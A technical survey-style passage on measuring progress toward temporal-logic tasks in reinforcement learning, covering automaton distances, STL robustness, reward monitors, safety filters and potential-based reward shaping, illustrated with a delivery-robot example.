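$$d_{\min}(u) \le 1 + d_{\min}(u') \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{\max}(u) \ge 1 + d_{\max}(u').$$

Following an edge from $u$ to $u'$ reduces the shortest distance by at most one, and may not reduce it at all. It reduces the longest distance by at least one, because adding the edge to the start of the longest path from $u'$ gives a path from $u$. Every change of state that leaves the task achievable therefore counts as progress under the longest distance.

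Using the longest path gives the agent credit for each stage of a long detour, even when a single edge would finish the task. The guarantee of the previous section also no longer holds, since the agent may finish in fewer than $d_{\max}$ steps. If the automaton has cycles, the inequality for $d_{\max}$ can fail, and finding the longest path without repeated states is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for all graphs. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues restricted the automata in their office experiments to acyclic ones.

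### Weighting edges by their labels

A hop count treats all edges alike, though one edge may accept half of all labels and another only one. Lacerda, Parker and Hawes, in *Optimal Policy Generation for Partially Satisfiable Co-Safe LTL Specifications*, introduced a progression metric for tasks that a robot may be unable to finish. Their planner first maximizes the probability of finishing the task and then the progress made towards it. Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, adopt a version of the metric for learning agents. The cost of an edge from $q$ to $q'$ is

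$$h(q,q') = \log_2 \frac{2^{|AP|}}{|\delta_{q,q'}|},$$

where $|AP|$ is the number of facts and $|\delta_{q,q'}|$ is the number of labels that lead from $q$ to $q'$. If independent coin flips decided which facts hold, the automaton would take this edge with probability $2^{-h}$. The distance to acceptance is then

$$d(q) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q \in F \\ \min_{q'} \big(d(q') + h(q,q')\big) & \text{if } q \text{ can reach } F \\ |AP| \cdot |Q| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

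The value for failure sinks is finite but always larger than the other values. An edge has weight at most $|AP|$, and a shortest path has at most $|Q|-1$ edges. Because edges now differ in weight, the program needs Dijkstra's algorithm, a shortest-path method for weighted graphs, instead of breadth-first search.

In the example that Kwon and colleagues use, a robot must collect an orange flag and a blue flag in either order and avoid a yellow one. The three facts give eight labels. Once the robot has one flag, four of the eight labels contain the missing flag, so the remaining distance is $\log_2(8/4) = 1$. The paper gives the initial state a distance of 2, which comes from the edge for collecting both flags at once. Two of the eight labels satisfy that edge, so its length is $\log_2(8/2) = 2$. If the robot collects the flags one after the other, the first edge has length 3, because only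 one label contains the first flag and nothing else, and the last edge brings the total to 4. None of the paper's three example routes collects both flags at once, but the edge for doing so still sets the initial distance. Without that edge, the first flag would count as 3 units of progress instead of 1.

Kwon and colleagues define the progress made by moving from $q$ to $q'$ as $\max\{0, d(q) - d(q')\}$, but set it to zero if the automaton can return from $q'$ to $q$. Otherwise an agent could keep collecting progress by going around a cycle. This condition suits tasks whose completed stages cannot be undone. If the robot could drop its parcel and have to fetch it again, t0 and t1 would lie on a cycle, and picking up the parcel would count as zero progress. The measure is useless for the hot-zone rule because h0, h1 and h2 all lie on one cycle.

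### Value iteration on the automaton

*Reward Machines* (2020) computes progress from the rewards attached to the edges. The method treats the automaton itself as a small decision process in which the agent chooses the next label freely. It starts with $v(u) = 0$ for every state and repeats the update

$$v(u) \leftarrow \max_\sigma \big( \delta_r(u,\sigma) + \gamma\, v(\delta_u(u,\sigma)) \big)$$

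until the values stop changing. Here $\sigma$ ranges over all labels, $\delta_r$ is the reward for reading $\sigma$ in state $u$, and $\delta_u$ is the next state.

The paper's example is again an errand for coffee, with a reward of 1 for completing it and $\gamma = 0.9$. Its machine has no edge for seeing the coffee and office labels together. The state after getting coffee has the value 1, because one more label earns the reward, and the initial state has the value 0.9. When success is the only source of reward, each unfinished state that can still succeed has the value $\gamma^{d-1}$, where $d$ is its distance to acceptance, so the values rank these states as the hop count does.

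The value and the hop count differ once several edges carry rewards. Suppose a robot can earn 0.5 by leaving the parcel at the front desk, one edge away, or 1 by taking it to the right office, three edges away. The office delivery is worth $0.9^2 = 0.81$, so it determines the value, even though the hop count is the distance to the front desk.

The update gives both the success state and the failure state the value 0, because no reward follows either, so $v$ alone does not distinguish a finished task from a failed one. The update also assumes the most favorable labels. With a reward of −1 for entering h3, the maximum gives h0, h1 and h2 the value 0, since a cool label is always available. To measure danger, the program has to use the worst label, for instance by assigning a reward of +1 to the violation, which gives h0, h1 and h2 the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

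Some methods need only the order of the scores. *RLAF* scores a run mainly by the number of subgoals completed in the right order, and breaks ties by how far the agent is from the next subgoal. It uses the scores only to decide which of two runs is better, then learns a reward function from these comparisons. Doubling every score would leave the comparisons the same, but doubling the distances would change the reward in methods that add them to it directly.

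### Tracking every part of the formula

A single number cannot show which parts of a task are complete. *Live LTL Progress Tracking* (Brindise, Langbort and Ornik, 2026) replaces it with a vector that has entries for every subformula. The method splits the formula into a tree, with the whole formula at the top and individual facts at the bottom. At each step of the run, the algorithm works upward from the facts and marks each subformula as true (1), false (0) or open (−1). It marks a subformula true or false only if no continuation of the run could change that value.

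Their example is an agent that must eventually collect two keys, $\lozenge\,\text{keyA} \wedge \lozenge\,\text{keyB}$. Measured from the start of the run, the upper part of the tree reads as follows:

| Subformula | No key | Key A only | Key B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lozenge\,\text{keyA} \wedge \lozenge\,\text{keyB}$ | open | open | open |
| $\lozenge\,\text{keyA}$ | open | true | open |
| $\lozenge\,\text{keyB}$ | open | open | true |

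The distance to acceptance is 1 in both of the last two columns, although the agent has to go to different places. The distance alone doesn't give a policy enough information to choose which key to look for. The automaton state does, because the automaton has separate states for "only A" and "only B". This is a reason to give the policy the state and to use the distance only for rewards or costs.

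The tracking vector can also carry information that the automaton state does not. When a program compiles the hot-zone rule and the delivery task into one automaton, all failures lead to the same sink state. If the robot overheats but still delivers the parcel, the vector marks the conjunction false, the hot-zone rule false and the delivery true, so it still shows which part failed. Brindise and colleagues make a similar comparison for the rule that $b$ must occur one step after every $a$. Its automaton has four states, while the rule's five subformulas allow up to $3^5 = 243$ combinations of values at each time step.

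A more detailed record does not always give information earlier. An "always" rule stays open until the run ends or breaks it, so the top entry for the hot-zone rule is the same in h0, h1 and h2. A program would have to work out from the lower entries how close the robot is to a violation. Brindise and colleagues prove that every "true" or "false" the algorithm returns is correct, but they allow it to return "open" when the formula's value is already settled. For "until", their pseudocode marks only the current step false when the formula fails, and leaves the earlier steps open until the run ends. So if the robot steps in a puddle on its way to the desk, the automaton enters tx immediately, but the vector's entry for the delivery, evaluated from the start of the run, stays open.

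To compare whole runs, the method merges repeated values in each row into a shorter signature, so that [0, 0, 1] becomes [0, 1]. This removes irrelevant differences in timing, but it can also remove the order of events. If each key fact holds only at the moment of pickup and the run continues after both pickups, "A then B" and "B then A" have the same signature, even though their unmerged vectors differ.

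The algorithm does not need to build an automaton. Its total computation is at most on the order of $2^L |\rho|^2$, where $L$ is the height of the tree and $|\rho|$ is the length of the run. But the vectors grow with the run, so a learner that included the full vectors in its state would have far more states than with a small automaton. Brindise and colleagues propose the vectors for exploration and rewards but report no learning experiments, so it is unknown whether the extra detail helps an agent learn.

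### Where counting misleads

Transitions that look alike in the automaton can take very different numbers of steps in the environment. In the flag example, one route Kwon and colleagues consider reaches a blue flag in 10 steps. Another reaches the orange flag in 16 steps and a blue flag 4 steps later. The automaton assigns the same distance to the states after either first flag, even though the first route runs out of time before reaching the orange flag. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the metric may not reflect how hard a transition is in a particular environment, and their method raises the distances during training when the agent gets stuck.

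The unit of distance also varies between automata. The robot's task automaton counts events, and the hot-zone automaton counts time steps. For the motor that may run hot for a minute, if the controller acts 40 times a second instead of 20, the distance to violation when the motor is cool doubles from about 1,200 to about 2,400, but the motor is no safer. The robot's distance to a delivery remains 2. Adding the two distances, or comparing them with one threshold, makes little sense without rescaling.

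An agent can have a large distance to violation and still be unable to avoid the violation. In the middle of the wide hot room, a robot in h1 is already certain to break the rule, but its distance to violation is 2. Its return distance is 1, even though its next step cannot be a cool one.

Redundant automaton states can also change some of the distances. Suppose a program compiles the hot-zone rule into an automaton with two copies of h0, one for the start of the run and one for every later cool step. This automaton accepts the same bad prefixes as the one with a single h0, but no edge leads back to its initial state, so the return distance from h1 and h2 is infinite. Extra copies of a state can also lengthen the longest path, or raise the weight of an edge in the progression metric by splitting its labels among several edges. The distances to acceptance and violation do not change, because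 they equal the length of the shortest continuation that completes the task or breaks the rule, which depends only on the traces the automaton accepts. Minimizing the automaton removes these differences by merging all states that accept the same continuations.

Minimizing the automaton does not help with the simplest safety rules. The automaton for "never touch lava" has one safe state and one violating state, so the distance to violation is 1 both for a robot at the edge of the lava and for one ten rooms away. A measure has to use the geometry or dynamics of the environment to tell them apart. The lava rule can also hide progress toward violating other rules. When a designer tracks several rules separately, the distance to the first violation is the smallest of their distances, so adding the lava rule to the hot-zone rule makes the combined distance 1 in h0, h1 and h2.

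## Distances that take the environment into account

Deadlines can make the hop count uninformative in the same way as the lava rule. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must reach the region $x \ge 4$ and $y \ge 4$ within four steps. The automaton has four live states, one for each step of the deadline, each with an edge straight to success. All four therefore have a distance to acceptance of 1, and a reward based on changes in that distance stays at zero until the agent succeeds. Suppose the agent starts at (0, 0) and moves one cell per step, with diagonal moves allowed. It then needs all four steps, so a single wasted step makes success impossible, but the distance to acceptance is still 1.

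### Measuring the distance to a guard

Balakrishnan and colleagues use symbolic automata, whose guards are inequalities over numerical variables instead of combinations of true-or-false facts. A program can then compute how far the current state $s$ is from satisfying a guard $\psi$:

$$\text{vpd}(s,\psi) = \min_{s' \text{ satisfies } \psi} d(s,s'),$$

where $d$ is an ordinary distance between points and vpd stands for "value-predicate distance". With the Manhattan distance, which adds the horizontal and vertical gaps, the agent is 8 away from the region at (0, 0) and 3 away at (3, 2).

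For a task with several stages, the method adds an estimate of the remaining route:

$$d_{\text{sym}}(s,q) = \min_{q'} \big( \text{vpd}(s,\psi_{q,q'}) + c(q,q') \big).$$

The minimum runs over the edges that make progress. The term $c(q,q')$ is zero if $q'$ is accepting. Otherwise it is the smallest total distance between successive guard regions along any remaining path. The distance between two regions is the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either region to the nearest point in the other.

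In one of the paper's tasks, an agent on a 25 × 25 grid must visit three corner regions, $A$, $B$ and $C$, in that order. If the cells are numbered from 0 to 24, the Manhattan version of the Hausdorff distance is 22 from $A$ to $B$ and 43 from $B$ to $C$. An agent at (10, 10) is 24 away from $A$, so its total distance is $24 + 22 + 43 = 89$. One step right or up lowers the total to 88, while the hop count stays at 3 until the agent enters $A$.

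The agent receives a reward for success and, at every step, a reward equal to the decrease in $d_{\text{sym}}$. The negative of $d_{\text{sym}}$ is therefore a potential, and Balakrishnan and colleagues rely on a known theorem that rewards based on a potential in this way leave the optimal policies unchanged.

They compared this reward with a reward for success alone and with an earlier method that uses the hop count, in four gridworlds where moves sometimes slip sideways. On a 6 × 6 grid with a deadline of about 15 steps, their agent was the fastest to find a policy that always succeeded, and the hop count did no better than the reward for success alone. In the three-corner task, agents trained with either of the other rewards had learned nothing useful after 50,000 epochs, while agents trained with the symbolic distance had successful runs relatively quickly. The hop count also did poorly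 in a patrol task with two regions.

The fourth gridworld contained walls. The agent could visit $A$, $B$ and then $D$, or go to $D$ by way of $C$. The route through $C$ has fewer edges in the automaton, but the walls make it much longer. The hop count drew agents towards $C$, and the symbolic distance did far better, but rewarding only success also worked well. The symbolic distance ignores walls too, so it helped mainly by not favouring the route through $C$.

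### Robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies temporal operators to numerical signals and can attach time limits to them, as in "eventually within 30 seconds". Each basic statement is a function $\mu$ of the state that is positive when the statement holds. For "more than 0.5 m from wet floor" it is $d_{\text{wet}} - 0.5$, and for "less than 0.5 m from the desk" it is $0.5 - d_{\text{desk}}$. The robustness $\rho$ of a larger formula follows from these rules:

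| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| $\neg\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi)$ |
| $\varphi \wedge \psi$ | the smaller of $\rho(\varphi)$ and $\rho(\psi)$ |
| $\varphi \vee \psi$ | the larger of the two |
| $\square\varphi$ | the minimum of $\rho(\varphi)$ over the steps |
| $\lozenge\varphi$ | the maximum of $\rho(\varphi)$ over the steps |
| $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ | the maximum over steps $i$ of the smaller of $\rho(\psi)$ at $i$ and the lowest $\rho(\varphi)$ before $i$ |

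A positive result means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative result means it does not. Suppose the delivery robot has picked up its parcel and must now keep more than 0.5 m from wet floor and get within 0.5 m of the desk. The table gives the formula's value on the run so far, with distances in metres.

| Step | To wet floor | To desk | "Always" part | "Eventually" part | Whole formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
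| 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The final value of 0.3 means that errors of less than 0.3 m in the measured distances would not change the verdict. The value rises at each step of the run, while the hop count would stay at 1 until the robot arrives.

Robustness has serious defects as a progress signal. The minimum in the rule for "and" hides progress on everything except the worst part. In the table, the robot goes from 3 m to 1 m from the wet floor, but this does not affect the value of the whole formula. Likewise, if the robot had to visit both the desk, 6 m away, and a charger, 9 m away, getting closer to only the desk would not raise the value. The maximum in the rule for "eventually" keeps only the closest approach so far. If the robot had to back away from 2 m to 5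 m to get around a shelf, the value would stay at −1.5 until the robot came closer than 2 m.

A violation can stop the value from changing. If the robot steps on wet floor, the "always" part drops to −0.5 and can never rise. Once the robot has been within 1 m of the desk, the whole formula's value stays at −0.5, whether the robot leaves the puddle, stands in it or finishes the delivery.

Robustness also depends on the past, so it is not a function of the environment state. Two robots in the same place have different robustness values if one came closer to the wet floor earlier. Several recent methods keep the numerical information but change how the agent stores or combines it.

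### Registers for minima and maxima

In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) build quantitative reward monitors, which are finite-state machines with registers. The registers hold the current value of each part of the formula being monitored, including running minima and maxima, and the monitor outputs the value of the whole formula as a reward at every step. All values lie between 0 and 1, so quantities measured in different units can be compared. For a pole balanced on a cart, the value of "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls linearly to 0 at a tilt of 0.209 radians.

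If a run breaks a safety formula, the monitor replaces every later reward, including those for other formulas, with a constant that is zero or negative. This discourages violations, but because the constant is the same everywhere, the agent has no reason to leave the unsafe area.

The paper's product pairs the environment state with the monitor's state but leaves out the register values, even though the reward depends on them. Two runs can therefore reach the same product state with different stored minima and receive different rewards. The agent also needs the register values as input for the rewards to be Markovian.

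Adalat and Belardinelli tested the monitors in twelve standard environments and scored each agent by how much of the task it completed. Quantitative monitors beat true-or-false monitors in every environment except Frozen Lake, a small gridworld. The gain was large in some physical control tasks. Agents with quantitative monitors scored 94.8% against 4.8% at swinging up a two-link arm, and 72.1% against 45.0% on a pendulum. In four of the six gridworlds, the gain was below two percentage points. They often kept true-or-false facts in the gridworlds because Manhattan distance ignores obstacles and can lead an agent to explore the wrong area. The environments' original handwritten rewards beat the quantitative monitors in nine of the twelve environments. The scoring also favours the quantitative monitors in at least the cart task, where completion is the average of the same two quantities that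 the monitor rewards.

### Averaging over obligations

Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, average instead of taking the minimum. They translate an STL formula into a timed automaton that creates a separate copy for each obligation when the formula imposes two at once. The run satisfies the formula only if every copy accepts. The policy receives an extra input, a memory list that records each copy's clock and weights over its possible automaton states. The weights sum to 1 across all copies, and the reward is proportional to the weight in accepting states. Progress on one obligation therefore counts toward the reward even if there is less progress on another.

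The numerical signal comes from simulated measurement noise. In the paper's example, an agent should stay within 1 unit of position 4. At position 3.1 it is 0.1 inside the boundary, so 60% of the weight moves as if it were inside and 40% as if it were outside. When the agent is more than half a unit from the boundary, all the weight moves according to the side it is on. The reward therefore encourages a safety margin near the boundary but does not guide an agent that is still far from its target.

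Bozkurt and colleagues show that a policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Lower returns are hard to interpret because of the averaging. A policy that always meets one of two obligations and always breaks the other never satisfies the formula, but it can collect a substantial return.

The experiments used five simulated environments, from a cart to a robotic hand. In each, a position signal had to rise above 3 and later fall below −3 while staying between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the signal to return to the range from −2 to 2 within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The baselines used robustness as their reward and either a window of up to 500 past observations or a recurrent network.

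On the easier version, the reward machines soon led to policies that satisfied the formula in every test run, and the baselines matched them in only one environment. On the harder version, the baselines did much worse, while the reward machines still reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates. A variant without the simulated noise satisfied the formulas about as often, but usually with smaller margins. The graded signal therefore contributed little to the satisfaction rates. They were mostly due to the automaton's memory and its acceptance-based reward, though the comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

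The memory list held at most 50 entries. A rule that creates many timed obligations at once can fill it, and the method then treats each new obligation as failed.

### A separate penalty for continued violation

*Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) uses a tree with STL formulas at its leaves as the specification. The inner nodes combine the parts in sequence, in parallel, as alternatives or as repetitions. For two parts in sequence, the program tries every point at which it could split the run in two and keeps the split that maximizes the lower of the two parts' satisfaction scores.

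The main reward is the change in the tree's robustness from one step to the next. To counter the freeze after a violation, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner add a penalty computed from the current state alone:

$$r^{\text{safety}}_t = \beta \sum_{g} \min\big(0,\ \rho_g(s_t)\big),$$

where $g$ ranges over the safety rules at the leaves and $\beta$ sets the scale. With $\beta = 0.5$, a robot that is 0.3 m too close to the wet floor loses 0.15 at every step until it moves away. For parallel nodes, the method can also reward changes in each child's robustness separately, so that the weakest child does not hide the others.

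The experiments used 20 random seeds per task. The hardest task was to steer a point mass to a target while avoiding circular hazards. The full method satisfied the specification in 64% of test runs, and plain robustness rewards in none. Without the safety penalty, the rate fell to 0%. With the penalty but without the method's curriculum, which trains parts of the tree before the whole, it was 37%. The rate also depended on the penalty's scale, rising from 20% at $\beta = 0.1$ to 72% at $\beta = 1$. Results varied widely between seeds. Eight of the 20 agents satisfied the specification in at least 90% of runs, and two never did.

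These results provide little evidence about the remedy for hidden progress. By default, the method switches off the separate rewards for children when one of them is a safety rule, and every parallel node in the experiments had such a child. With the rewards switched on, the rate rose from 64% to 70%, a difference within the statistical error.

### The best outcome still achievable

All these measures score the current state or the run so far. The exact version of the idea is a value function over the product MDP, which measures the best outcome that the agent can still achieve. For a safety automaton, one such value is the least achievable probability of violation:

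$$p(s,q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } q \in F \\ \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\; p\big(s', \delta(q,L(s'))\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Setting $p = 1$ everywhere also solves these equations, so the right solution is the smallest one. In the middle of the wide hot room, $p$ is already 1 in h1. For tasks, the matching value is the greatest achievable probability of success. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that if the only reward is a fixed, undiscounted $d_{\max}$ for success, a policy's value is $d_{\max}$ times its probability of success.

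The other exact measure is the best achievable robustness. Suppose a cart is 1 m from the lava and rolls towards it at 2 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 1 m/s every second. It needs 2 m to stop, so its best achievable robustness is −1 m, although its current distance is +1 m. The best achievable robustness is 1 m from 3 m away and 28 m from 30 m away. The violation probability is 0 in both cases. Robustness can therefore rank safe states that have the same violation probability. Other value functions give the expected time to violation or the lowest safety value along the run.

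When outcomes are random, average robustness and the probability of satisfying the rule can favour different policies. A policy that keeps a margin of 2 m in 70% of runs and breaks the rule very slightly in the rest has an average robustness of about 1.4. A policy that always keeps a margin of 1 m has an average of only 1, but never breaks the rule. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner point out that their own reward has this problem.

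### Building the value from smaller parts

In *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) work with the best achievable robustness in deterministic environments. Earlier work had shown how to split such a value into the values of smaller formulas. Replacing $\varphi$ in $q\,\mathsf{U}\,\varphi$ with its value function, which depends only on the current state, does not change the value of the whole formula.

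For the delivery task, the program first computes the best achievable robustness of "stay dry until the desk" from every position. It then solves "stay dry until picking up a parcel at a place where that value is high". If there were two shelves, one behind a locked door, the second computation would take the door into account, whereas the symbolic distance would only add up straight-line distances.

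However, a value function of this kind does not by itself ensure that the agent makes progress. In an example from So and colleagues, the agent can move to either of two states, 0 and 1, at every step and must eventually reach 1. Success remains possible after any action, so every action has the same Q-value, and an agent that always picks an action with the highest Q-value may stay in state 0 forever.

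They find the smallest number of steps within which the agent can still achieve the best value, and have the agent act as if that were the deadline. For the delivery, this is the number of moves to the parcel along a route with the best possible margin. After the pickup, the agent switches to the policy for the inner formula, with a new count for the moves to the desk. The count serves as the distance to acceptance, but it measures steps in the environment instead of edges in the automaton.

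The method covers many formulas but not all. For example, "always" may apply only to plain facts or to certain "until" formulas. The hot-zone rule does not fit as written, because its "always" applies to statements about the next two steps. On the product, the rule becomes "never be in h3", which does fit. But "in h3" is either true or false, so the resulting value no longer contains a margin in metres.

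The value can also serve as a safety filter. The filter accepts a proposed action if its Q-value is at least zero, and otherwise replaces it with the action that has the highest Q-value. A proof by So and colleagues shows that, with this filter, an agent that starts where it can satisfy the specification will always remain able to satisfy it. This guarantees that the agent does satisfy it if every "until" and "eventually" in the formula has a time limit. Without a limit, the filter could let the robot postpone its delivery forever.

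In their demonstrations, a small drone and a pair of simulated agents had to avoid collisions and keep visiting several places. Filters for the full specification led to successful runs, while filters for the safety part alone left the systems stuck. Both specifications contain "eventually" without a time limit, so the guarantee does not cover them.

The measures differ in what a designer has to know about the environment:

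| Measure | What it requires | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hop count | the automaton | the agent's position within a stage |
| Symbolic distance | coordinates and an inequality for each region | walls, speed and slipping |
| Robustness and quantitative monitors | a numerical signal for each fact | whether the agent can still improve the value |
| Reward machines for STL | the signals, elapsed times and a noise level | distance to a far target |
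| Behavior-tree reward | the signals and a scale for each penalty | whether the agent can avoid a coming violation |
| Least violation probability | transition probabilities, or experience to estimate them | differences between states with equal risk |
| Best achievable robustness | the signals and the dynamics, or experience to learn the values | the likelihood of failure |

A program can compute the measures in the first five rows before the agent learns anything. The last two require a model of the environment or a long period of learning. An agent that learns the violation probability purely by trial and error has to break the rule to find out where violations are likely.

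## Adding the distance to the reward

If a distance is easy to compute, as the hop count is, a designer can use it to give the agent earlier feedback. Without this feedback, the delivery robot receives no reward until it reaches the desk. Adding such feedback to the reward is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for progress as it learned to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent rode in circles and collected the progress reward repeatedly.

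The robot could do the same if it were able to drop its parcel and pick it up again. Suppose each pickup and the delivery earn a reward of 1, dropping the parcel has no penalty, and the discount factor is 0.9. Delivering right after the first pickup gives a return of $1 + 0.9 = 1.9$. Picking up the parcel every other step forever gives $1/(1-0.81) \approx 5.3$, so the best policy never delivers.

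### Paying for changes in potential

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell gave a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, a number for each state, and adds its discounted change to the reward:

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(q') - \Phi(q).$$

Here $q$ and $q'$ are the automaton states before and after the step. The potential can also depend on the environment state, so it can use the symbolic distance or any other measure on the product MDP.

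For the delivery robot, let $\Phi$ be minus the distance to acceptance, so that t0 has potential −2, t1 has −1 and t2 has 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the added rewards are:

| Step | Added reward |
|---|---|
| wait in t0 | $0.9 \times (-2) + 2 = 0.2$ |
| t0 to t1 (pick up the parcel) | $0.9 \times (-1) + 2 = 1.1$ |
| wait in t1 | $0.9 \times (-1) + 1 = 0.1$ |
| t1 to t2 (deliver) | $0 + 1 = 1.0$ |

If the robot picks up the parcel and delivers it in two steps, the discounted total is $1.1 + 0.9 \times 1.0 = 2.0$. If it waits one step first, the total is $0.2 + 0.9 \times 1.1 + 0.81 \times 1.0 = 2.0$. The reward of 0.2 for waiting offsets the delay, which reduces the future total of 2.0 by a tenth. Even a robot that waits forever receives $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2.0$.

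The robot no longer gains by dropping the parcel either. A step from t1 back to t0 would add $0.9 \times (-2) + 1 = -0.8$. A robot that picks up the parcel, drops it, and then completes the delivery receives $1.1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.81 \times 2.0 = 2.0$.

### Why the optimal policies stay the same

The totals agree because the added rewards cancel in pairs. Over a run of $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(q_{t+1}) - \Phi(q_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(q_T) - \Phi(q_0).$$

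Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because the sum includes $+\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(q_{t+1})$ when the agent arrives and $-\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(q_{t+1})$ when it leaves. If $\Phi$ is bounded and $\gamma < 1$, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(q_T)$ shrinks to zero as the run goes on. Only $-\Phi(q_0)$ remains, which is 2.0 for the robot.

This holds for every run, so it also holds for the average over runs, however random the environment is. For every policy $\pi$,

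$$V'_\pi(s,q) = V_\pi(s,q) - \Phi(q) \qquad\text{and}\qquad Q'_\pi\big((s,q),a\big) = Q_\pi\big((s,q),a\big) - \Phi(q).$$

The subtracted number does not depend on the policy or the action, so shaping does not change how all policies rank from a given start or which policies are optimal.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other bonus that depends only on the current transition preserves the optimal policies in every environment. Other forms work under extra assumptions. Generalized reward matching, which Bahrpeyma describes for episodic tasks, adds a bonus and cancels it before the episode ends. To cancel a bonus of 1 after 15 steps with $\gamma = 0.9$, it has to subtract $1/0.9^{15} \approx 4.9$.

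The discount factor in the shaping term must match the learner's. If the designer leaves it out and uses the plain decrease in distance, the shaping reward is 0 for waiting and 1 each for the pickup and the delivery. The discounted total is 1.9 for a direct delivery and 1.71 after one wait. This rewards early progress, which can make an agent prefer a nearby subgoal to finishing the task.

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping in Q-learning with a table is equivalent to changing the initial estimates. A learner that receives the shaping reward and starts with all estimates at 0 behaves exactly like an unshaped learner that starts with its estimates at $\Phi(q)$, as long as both choose actions by comparing estimates within a state. For the robot, shaping has the same effect as starting every estimate at −2 in t0 and at −1 in t1, and experience gradually corrects these initial guesses.

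This equivalence need not hold with neural networks. In theory, adding a constant to every state's potential does not change which policy is best, but Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that doing so measurably improved deep reinforcement learning.

The proof also does not show that shaping speeds up learning. One explanation for why shaping helps is that it shortens the reward horizon, the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. If the shelf is 40 steps from the start and the desk is another 40 steps away, a hop-count potential cuts the wait for the first informative reward from 80 steps to 40. Within each stage, the potential adds the same amount at every step, so it does not help the robot find the shelf.

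### What happens at the end of an episode

When an episode ends, the sum stops at $\gamma^T\Phi(q_T)$, which no longer shrinks to zero. If this term differs between endings, shaping changes the objective. The usual remedy is to give every terminal state the potential 0. Bahrpeyma cites a proof by Grześ (2017) that breaking this condition can change the policy a learner converges to.

The remedy rewards entering the failure sink. If an episode ends at tx and tx has potential 0, stepping in a puddle from t0 immediately adds $0 + 2 = 2.0$. A successful robot collects the same total in added reward, but the failing robot gets it all at once. If the delivery itself earns 1, a direct delivery returns $2.0 + 0.9 = 2.9$ and an immediate failure returns 2.0, so the optimal policy still delivers. But if a robot has never reached the desk, after a few episodes its estimate for stepping in the puddle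 approaches 2.0, while its estimates for other actions are still close to 0.

Under the initial-guess interpretation, potentials of −2 and −1 mean that the learner starts with low value estimates for every unfinished state, so a failure worth 0 looks like an improvement. Positive potentials reverse this. If t0 has potential 1, t1 has 2 and both endings have 0, then waiting in t0 adds −0.1, the pickup adds 0.8, and failing adds −1 from t0 and −2 from t1. Delivering also adds −2, so the discounted total is −1 for both success and failure. The optimal policies do not change, but the puddle no longer looks attractive early in learning.

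A designer might instead give tx a large negative potential. Kwon and colleagues assign failure sinks the distance $|AP| \cdot |Q|$, which is $4 \times 4 = 16$ for the robot. With −16 as the potential of tx, failing from t0 would add $0.9 \times (-16) + 2 = -12.4$. If the episode continued, each later step in tx would add $0.9 \times (-16) + 16 = 1.6$, and these rewards would bring the discounted total back to 2.0. If the episode ends at tx, the robot never receives them, and the potential acts as a penalty of 14.4.

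Such a penalty can change the best policy. Suppose a short route delivers the parcel in two steps but has a 10% risk of a puddle on the first step, and a dry route takes five steps. With a reward of 1 for the delivery, the short route is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and the dry route $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. The penalty lowers the value of the short route by 1.44, so the dry route becomes better. The designer may want this result, but an explicit penalty is a better way to get it, because the size of the hidden penalty depends on details of the automaton. For example, adding one irrelevant fact to the alphabet would raise the distance from 16 to 20.

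An infinite distance causes worse problems. If tx has potential $-\infty$, entering it adds $-\infty$ to the reward, and staying there adds $-\infty + \infty$, which is undefined. A single failure also sets the learner's estimate for the action to $-\infty$ permanently, because averaging it with finite numbers still gives $-\infty$. If every move carries a small risk of slipping into a puddle, all the estimates eventually become $-\infty$ and the agent can no longer compare actions. The same problems arise with a potential based on the return distance, which can be infinite even when the agent has not broken the rule. The designer must replace these infinities with finite numbers.

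### Revising the potential during training

Hop counts can be misleading, so a designer may want to correct the potential as the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 how to do this without changing the optimal policies. The shaping term uses the potential in force at each moment,

$$\gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(q') - \Phi_k(q),$$

where $\Phi_k$ is the potential when the agent leaves $q$ and $\Phi_{k+1}$ the potential when it arrives in $q'$. The potentials must stay bounded, or, in a task with episodes, terminal states must keep a fixed potential such as 0.

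Suppose the robot waits one step in t0 while the designer doubles all distances. The wait adds $0.9 \times (-4) + 2 = -1.6$. The pickup then adds $0.9 \times (-2) + 4 = 2.2$, and the delivery adds 2. The discounted total is $-1.6 + 1.98 + 1.62 = 2.0$, as before. If the program instead used the old potential for both parts of the wait, that step would add 0.2 and the total would be 3.8, so the robot would gain by waiting for the revision.

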